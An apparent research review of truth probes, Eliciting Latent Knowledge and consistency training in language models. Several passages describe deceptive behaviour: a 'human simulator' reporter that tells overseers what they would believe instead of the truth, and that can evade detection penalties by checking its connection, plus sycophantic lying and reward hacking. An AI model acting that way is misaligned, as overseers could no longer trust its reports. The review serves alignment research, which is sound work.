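One test used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and political stance. When the prompt asked for correctness, most methods did badly because political leaning was the more salient feature. The same happened with news comments, where toxicity was more salient than the other properties that the prompts asked about. Political leaning and toxicity were already present in the data, so neither had to be added for the tests.

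Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined the unsupervised objective with labels from an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, hoping the labels would steer the probe towards truth. The other combined several unsupervised predictors, in case one of them had learned the right feature. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

They also report difficulties when a dataset contains mostly true statements, or statements with no definite answer. Both difficulties have a basis in the CCS procedure. If every program in a training set is safe, step 3 prevents the probe from confidently classifying them all as safe. The second term of the loss penalizes uncertain outputs, even for a normative political claim or a matter of taste.

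### A reporter of what people would believe

Labels for easy questions would exclude "Banana", but they might not exclude a rival described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper is about getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its users cannot see. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose among the actions by looking at the predicted video. Some actions might lead to a video of a safe diamond because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that video, the system has to represent the tampering in some form.

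Christiano and colleagues consider training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal state. People supply answers for scenes simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two reporters fit these answers equally well:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the scene into terms that people use. If the predictor represents the diamond as stolen, it answers that the diamond is gone.
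- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and computes what a person who saw them would believe. If the tampering is good enough, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Both give the same answers on every training scene, so their training error is identical. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

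The human simulator can also be invariant across prompts. Its answer depends on the video and the actions, which stay the same when someone rewords the question, asks it in French or adds a persona. It can give opposite answers to "Is the diamond there?" and "Is the diamond gone?", and if the simulated person reasons well, its answers will be logically consistent. Real people respond to the way a question is phrased, so training for invariance would penalize a reporter that copied this, but not one that always computed what a person would conclude from a standard wording.

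Demanding too much invariance would favour the wrong reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same video. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, and the direct translator does not. Anyone who counted the change between these worlds as an admissible transformation, to use Nozick's term, would reject the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, because its answers vary.

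Some of the proposals therefore treated invariance as a warning sign and penalized reporters that work with many predictors. The human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it would work with many predictors, while the direct translator depends on the internal workings of one. But a human simulator can avoid this penalty by first checking whether it is connected to its usual predictor and giving inconsistent answers if it is not.

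Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state also fails, because a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers and pick any world that matches the video. Requiring consistent answers limits which worlds the reporter can pick, but the center notes that it leaves some facts open. For example, it doesn't settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera, because either answer fits everything people can observe.

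### The 2026 impossibility result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difficulty as a theorem. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. Honest and truthful answers are the same when the system is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer.

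In their setting, an evaluator scores each answer by whether it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in any training condition but would make some in a condition outside training. The argument then has three steps:

1. In training, the answer most likely to be true is always the answer that the evaluator accepts. The goals "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator accepts" therefore reward the same behaviour.
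2. A system that pursues the second goal in all conditions performs perfectly in training.
3. In a condition where the evaluator errs, this system gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although an honest system would not.

Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. This generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and makes no errors on the training set. A model trained on these labels may learn to detect correct programs or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the two differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, then under some further technical conditions, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

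The main theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training. The paper defines this as meaning that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of them. If training reliably favoured direct translation, perhaps because it was simpler, the theorem would not apply. The abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty. The theorem proves that a dishonest result is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

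Friedl and colleagues make several other assumptions that mostly simplify the problem. They assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of these variables. An advanced system might instead use concepts that do not match human ones, which would make it harder even to define an honest answer.

Whether varying the contexts avoids the result depends on what varies. Adding conditions in which the evaluator is still right only enlarges the training set, and the theorem holds as long as the evaluator would err elsewhere. Adding a penalty for answers that change with the prompt alters the objective, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. But the same argument works, because an honest system and an evaluation simulator can both have a penalty of zero. Training on the evaluator's verdicts in conditions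 where it makes predictable mistakes would favour the simulator.

Contexts that add new observations can expose a wrong answer. If a second camera showed an empty pedestal, a reporter that simulated a person watching one camera at a time would give conflicting answers. People would then know that one answer was wrong and could inspect the vault. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many sensors but do not want to rely on them, since a sufficiently capable system might find actions that fool them all.

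### Facts that would single out truth

The most direct way to narrow down the possible features is to add correct answers to some questions. With 20 independent statements and no other assumptions, each correct label halves the number of possible labelings, so it takes all 20 labels to leave only one. Far fewer are enough if the candidate features are few and known. Ten well-chosen questions could in principle separate 1,000 candidates, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. But a label helps only if the candidates disagree on that question. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on scenes that people judge correctly, so only correct labels on scenes that would fool people can separate them, and one such label could be enough.

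Such labels have to come from something other than the evaluator's current judgment, for example opening the vault or waiting for the outcome. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed the planet until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Unlike a rewording of the calculation, the observation could have contradicted it.

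Another possibility is to find contexts in which every rival changes and truth does not, as IRM requires of its environments. Excluding "what most people believe" would require contexts from communities with different beliefs about the same facts, and excluding one community's beliefs would require sources that disagree with it. As with grass and fences, a rival that nobody has thought of may be constant across all the contexts collected. Someone must also know that the facts did not change between contexts.

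An unsupervised method could find truth without more data if truth were always the language model's most salient feature, or its simplest consistent one. The experiments on political statements and news comments show that the salience assumption fails on some ordinary data, and without labels a user cannot tell whether the assumption holds for a new dataset.

Finally, developers could give feedback on a system's internal workings as well as its answers. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on behaviour, and they leave feedback on internal workings to future work. It would help to identify which part of the network represents the system's beliefs. Some prize proposals compared a reporter's internal workings with those of a model of human behaviour, but for now these also have a counterexample, a human simulator whose computation is too scrambled for the comparison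 to reveal it.

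## Tests of invariance across prompts in language models

Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with his procedure, but other researchers have tested two assumptions behind it. The first is that a language model contains a truth signal that stays the same when the prompt changes, and their results support this for some changes of prompt. The second is that selecting for signals that stay the same will find the truth signal, and their results give this little support.

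Most of these experiments use linear probes trained on statements that researchers have labeled true or false. A probe's weights define a "truth direction" in activation space, and statements further along it get higher scores. The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe almost always scores the false item higher.

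### Truth directions that move with the prompt

A prompt can contain evidence, so a good truth signal should change with relevant evidence but not with irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues tested this by taking school science questions with proposed answers and inserting, between question and answer, a premise that supported or contradicted the answer. In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But random characters in place of the premise moved the probability 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on examples with premises lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, so irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text.

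Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of another model, OLMo 7B. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version, the probes responded more strongly to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with the model's own assessment. A probe on such a model may partly track what follows from the prompt, which can be false if the prompt contains false claims.

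In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept each statement fixed and changed only the prompt around it. They used four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The nine tasks included facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", negations, pairs of facts, counting cities in a list and checking arithmetic. At every layer, they trained one probe on the bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:".

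They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For simple facts, negations and pairs of facts, adding the request made the direction almost perpendicular to the original. For counting and arithmetic, the two directions were more alike, but only in the last layers. Rewording the request had much less effect than adding it, since four differently worded requests to assess a statement gave very similar directions.

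A probe trained on one prompt can still work on another when the directions learned from each are perpendicular, because true and false statements can differ along both directions at once. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested the probes trained on bare statements on activations from the prompt with the request. Performance fell sharply at some layers for simple facts and their negations, and sharply at all layers for counting. It fell less for arithmetic.

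Control prompts complicate the explanation. Putting the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright" before the statement and "Answer:" after it also moved the direction, though less than a real request did. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the direction close to that of the bare statement. This may be because the activations after "Answer:" also encode the reply the model is about to give.

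The layer also matters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain facts ranked them almost perfectly but had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. Changing the prompt did not help with harder tasks. A probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

Rewording the question can reduce performance more than rewording the request. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an honesty direction using models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. In five model architectures, the direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those in training, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Even replacing individual words caused this drop. These directions come from deliberately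 altered models, so the result may not apply to ordinary truth probes.

### How much one choice of prompt decides

Many researchers find a direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much the resulting direction depends on the prompts' wording. The main tests concern evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether someone is testing it, but researchers also use this method to find truth directions.

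Noël wrapped identical task texts in six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use. Each of the 36 possible pairs gave one direction per model, across ten models. Directions built from the same pair on different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The choice of phrasing could reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and signal strength ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the phrasing. It was positive for 21 phrasings and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the score.

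Adding test items would hardly make the ranking of models more reliable. Noël uses a reliability coefficient that is 1 when a study ranks the models perfectly reliably. With one pair of phrasings, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited phrasings would raise it to 0.54. Adding items in one phrasing is like adding photographs from one country, because neither shows what changes in other phrasings or countries.

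Another weakness of the test set was that a simple classifier using only which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responds to format could therefore score well without representing evaluation.

These figures may not apply to truth. Poulis and colleagues found much closer agreement between directions, but they compared only four wordings of the request. Both studies used small models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one that also covers negated statements agree more closely in more capable models.

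### Signals that hold in several contexts

A model may have a more general direction even if one direction fails in a new context. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of true and false statements. Probes for any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and lying in settings that invert the usual expectations. A probe trained on the inverted setting had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

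A single probe trained on all the settings together did well on each of them, so a shared direction existed, but the researchers needed labels from every setting to find it. The chat-tuned models also separated sycophantic lying from other falsehoods more than their base versions did, so later training can change which contexts share a signal.

A narrow choice of contexts can also make two different properties indistinguishable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes trained to tell an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. Suppose that the two instructions are equally common, and that the model lies with probability $d_h$ under the honest one and $d_d$ under the deceptive one. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" then agree on a share

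$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of the trials. With lying rates of 5% and 95%, they agree 95% of the time, so a probe that detects the instruction looks like a good lie detector. If the model always complies, the labels agree on every trial and no amount of such data can separate them.

A truth probe trained only on contexts where a model follows instructions to be honest has a similar problem, because the truth and the model's output mostly match there. The paper warns that such a probe can perform below chance when the model is instructed to deceive, even if the activations still encode the truth. It recommends training on both kinds of context when labeled deceptive examples exist, and testing one fixed direction in every context.

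### Removing what changes with the instruction

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, offer the best evidence that comparing prompts can recover a stable signal. They separate a model's judgment, such as whether an answer is correct, from the way the instruction requires the model to express it. Their method has five steps:

1. Have a model answer a question, then ask "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." Record the activations just before it replies.
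2. Fit a linear probe using correctness labels. Its direction $w$ is the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones.
3. Ask about the same answers under other instructions, such as replying with True or False, or with A or B. For each answer, subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another.
4. Find the directions that recur in these differences, usually about eight, and make them the columns of a matrix $E$.
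5. Remove the part of the probe that lies along them, which leaves $w' = (I - EE^\top)w$.

Steps 3 and 4 use no labels. They also include pairs of ordinary and negated questions from two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose that the activations have two coordinates, $(j, 2m)$, and that the model's judgments are all right. The judgment $j$ is $+1$ if the model judges the answer correct and $-1$ if not, and the planned word $m$ is $+1$ for "Yes" and $-1$ for "No". Under the ordinary question, $m = j$, so the probe's direction is proportional to $(1, 2)$ and its score is $j + 4m = 5j$. If the question becomes "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", then $m = -j$ and the score is $-3j$, so the probe scores incorrect answers above correct ones.

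The two activations differ by $(0, 4j)$, so they differ only in the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the direction $(1, 0)$, which gives the score $j$ under both questions. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the average activation is the same under both questions, so erasing all linear information about which instruction the prompt contained would not help. When Jang and colleagues tried such an erasure, the median AUROC on negated questions rose only from 0.694 to 0.695.

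The table gives the AUROC against the correctness labels, averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset. Jang and colleagues kept all four conditions out of steps 3 and 4, although those steps included negated questions from the other two tasks.

| Condition | Model's own reply | Original probe | After removal | Probe with labels from two other formats | Probe with labels from this condition |
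|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.771 | 0.803 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.805 |

The repaired probe comes close to one trained with labels in each condition. This also held for the two other tasks, where removal raised the AUROC on negated questions from 0.504 to 0.827 for whether a statement follows and from 0.480 to 0.891 for safety. Larger models had the same problem. In Qwen2.5 32B, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.42 on negated questions, and the repaired probe came within 0.007 of one trained on them.

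The disruption starts late in the network. Halfway through, the original probe had an AUROC of about 0.78 whether the question was ordinary, negated or one where "No" meant correct. Nine tenths of the way through, its AUROC was 0.81 on the ordinary question and about 0.64 on the other two. This agrees with the simplified case, in which the planned reply causes the failure. It may also explain why "Answer:" mattered in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues.

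### What the invariance step adds

The correctness labels in step 2 determined the probe's direction, and the label-free steps removed the part that made it fail on negated questions. The improvement from 0.650 to 0.802 therefore does not mean that the method identified truth without labels. On the ordinary question, removal changed the AUROC only from 0.815 to 0.818, so it mainly restored performance that the labels had already achieved.

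The repaired probe also does not clearly beat a probe trained with labels from more than one prompt. Jang and colleagues trained a probe with labels under two other reply formats, and it reached 0.794 on negated questions, against 0.802 for the repaired probe. The practical benefit of the repair is that it does not require labeling activations from a second format.

The kind of variation also matters. The AUROC on negated questions rose to 0.733 when steps 3 and 4 used only changes of reply format, and to 0.801 when they used only the negated questions from other tasks. Someone therefore had to know that negation was a nuisance and include examples of it, though not from the same task.

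Removing about eight directions also leaves more than 4,000 independent directions, because Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer. If the length of the proposed answer formed a third coordinate in the simplified case, it would stay the same under every instruction, so the removal would not eliminate it. Whether the final probe used it would depend on the labels.

Jang and colleagues also fitted the probe without correctness labels, using the model's own replies to the ordinary question as targets. They then measured how well it predicted those replies from activations under the negated question. Removal raised the median AUROC from 0.354 to 0.925. On examples where the model's two replies contradicted each other, after removal, the probe still followed the judgment the model expressed under the ordinary question.

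That is good evidence that the model's judgment can persist when a change of instruction garbles its reply, but not that the judgment is true. The ordinary replies had an AUROC of only 0.788 against the correctness labels, and a probe that reproduces them will reproduce their mistakes. The experiments also cover only yes-or-no judgments with short replies.

### Selecting for sameness without labels

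EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, built paraphrase invariance into the training of an unsupervised probe with a method called VINC-S. The group reasoned that a logically consistent person would give roughly the same credence to all statements with a similar meaning. VINC-S therefore favours a direction in the model's activations along which paraphrases get similar scores, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and the scores of different statements vary widely.

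The variation requirement rules out a constant answer, which would be trivially invariant, but it also favours whatever feature stands out most. Political leaning could meet all three requirements, because paraphrasing a claim usually preserves its leaning, negating the claim often reverses it, and political statements vary widely in leaning.

Canavan and colleagues tested how far salient features mislead several unsupervised methods, including CCS, as well as probes trained on labels from an easier task. They took school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was correct. In three versions of the test, they added a feature to a randomly chosen solution or its description:

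- A professor in the prompt agrees with the solution.
- The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- The solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation and within 2 with the tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient feature to the model. They did not measure salience separately, though, so their evidence for this explanation is the same drops in accuracy that it is meant to explain.

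They also tried Cluster-Norm, which sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately to reduce the influence of such features. Cluster-Norm did not noticeably improve the accuracy of CCS or principal component analysis when the professor's opinion was present.

Comparing prompts with and without the professor could expose this feature, but it would not help in the earlier tests on political statements and news comments, where the misleading property belonged to the text itself. On the political statements, nearly every method followed political leaning whether the prompt asked for political leaning or correctness. Only combinations of many principal-component probes followed correctness more closely when asked for it. On the news comments, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, only a prompting method that gives the model its own earlier answers as examples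 clearly avoided following toxicity instead.

These failures involve too much invariance. The predictions followed the same property even when the question and its right answers changed. A test that gave methods higher scores for keeping the same answers under both prompts would reward these failures.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training applies invariance to the language model itself by training it to respond the same way to a prompt with or without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares training on the model's outputs with training on its internal activations. Training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

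*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions. A teacher sees only the question, while the student also sees a statement from the user promoting a wrong answer. The student learns from the teacher's response, so the training target is the model's answer without that statement, whether or not that answer is correct.

Such training can raise a model's accuracy on prompts with a misleading cue, but only toward its accuracy without the cue. The table gives an invented example in which training makes the model ignore the cue completely.

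| Prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70% | 70% |
| Cue to a wrong answer | 50% | 70% |
| Cue to the right answer | 85% | 70% |

The model's accuracy rises 20 points when the cue is wrong and falls 15 points when the cue is right. If cues were right more than about 57% of the time, its accuracy on prompts with cues would fall overall. The model learns nothing new about the questions either way, and it repeats with a cue any error it makes without one.

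*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports this pattern in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data with four consistency methods. All four methods reduced the cue's influence on answers, whether the cue was right or wrong, and none taught the models when to trust it. The effect appeared mostly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training. The models replied with a single letter, but some of the methods were designed for models that write out their reasoning first, so those methods might do better in that setting.

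Consistency training can also strengthen the flaw it is supposed to remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) finds that these methods reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. To find out why, the researchers compared the labels that a smaller and a larger Llama model gave to identical prompts. The label distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers were already consistent, so selecting for agreement kept them.

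The opposite results for sycophancy probably come from differences in what the training compares. A sycophantic model answers a prompt differently when it includes the user's opinion, and training that compares answers with and without the opinion can penalize the difference. If training instead compares several answers to a prompt that always includes the opinion, they may all agree with the user, which leaves no difference to penalize. The paper recommends safety tests after any consistency training, including for models already trained with human feedback.
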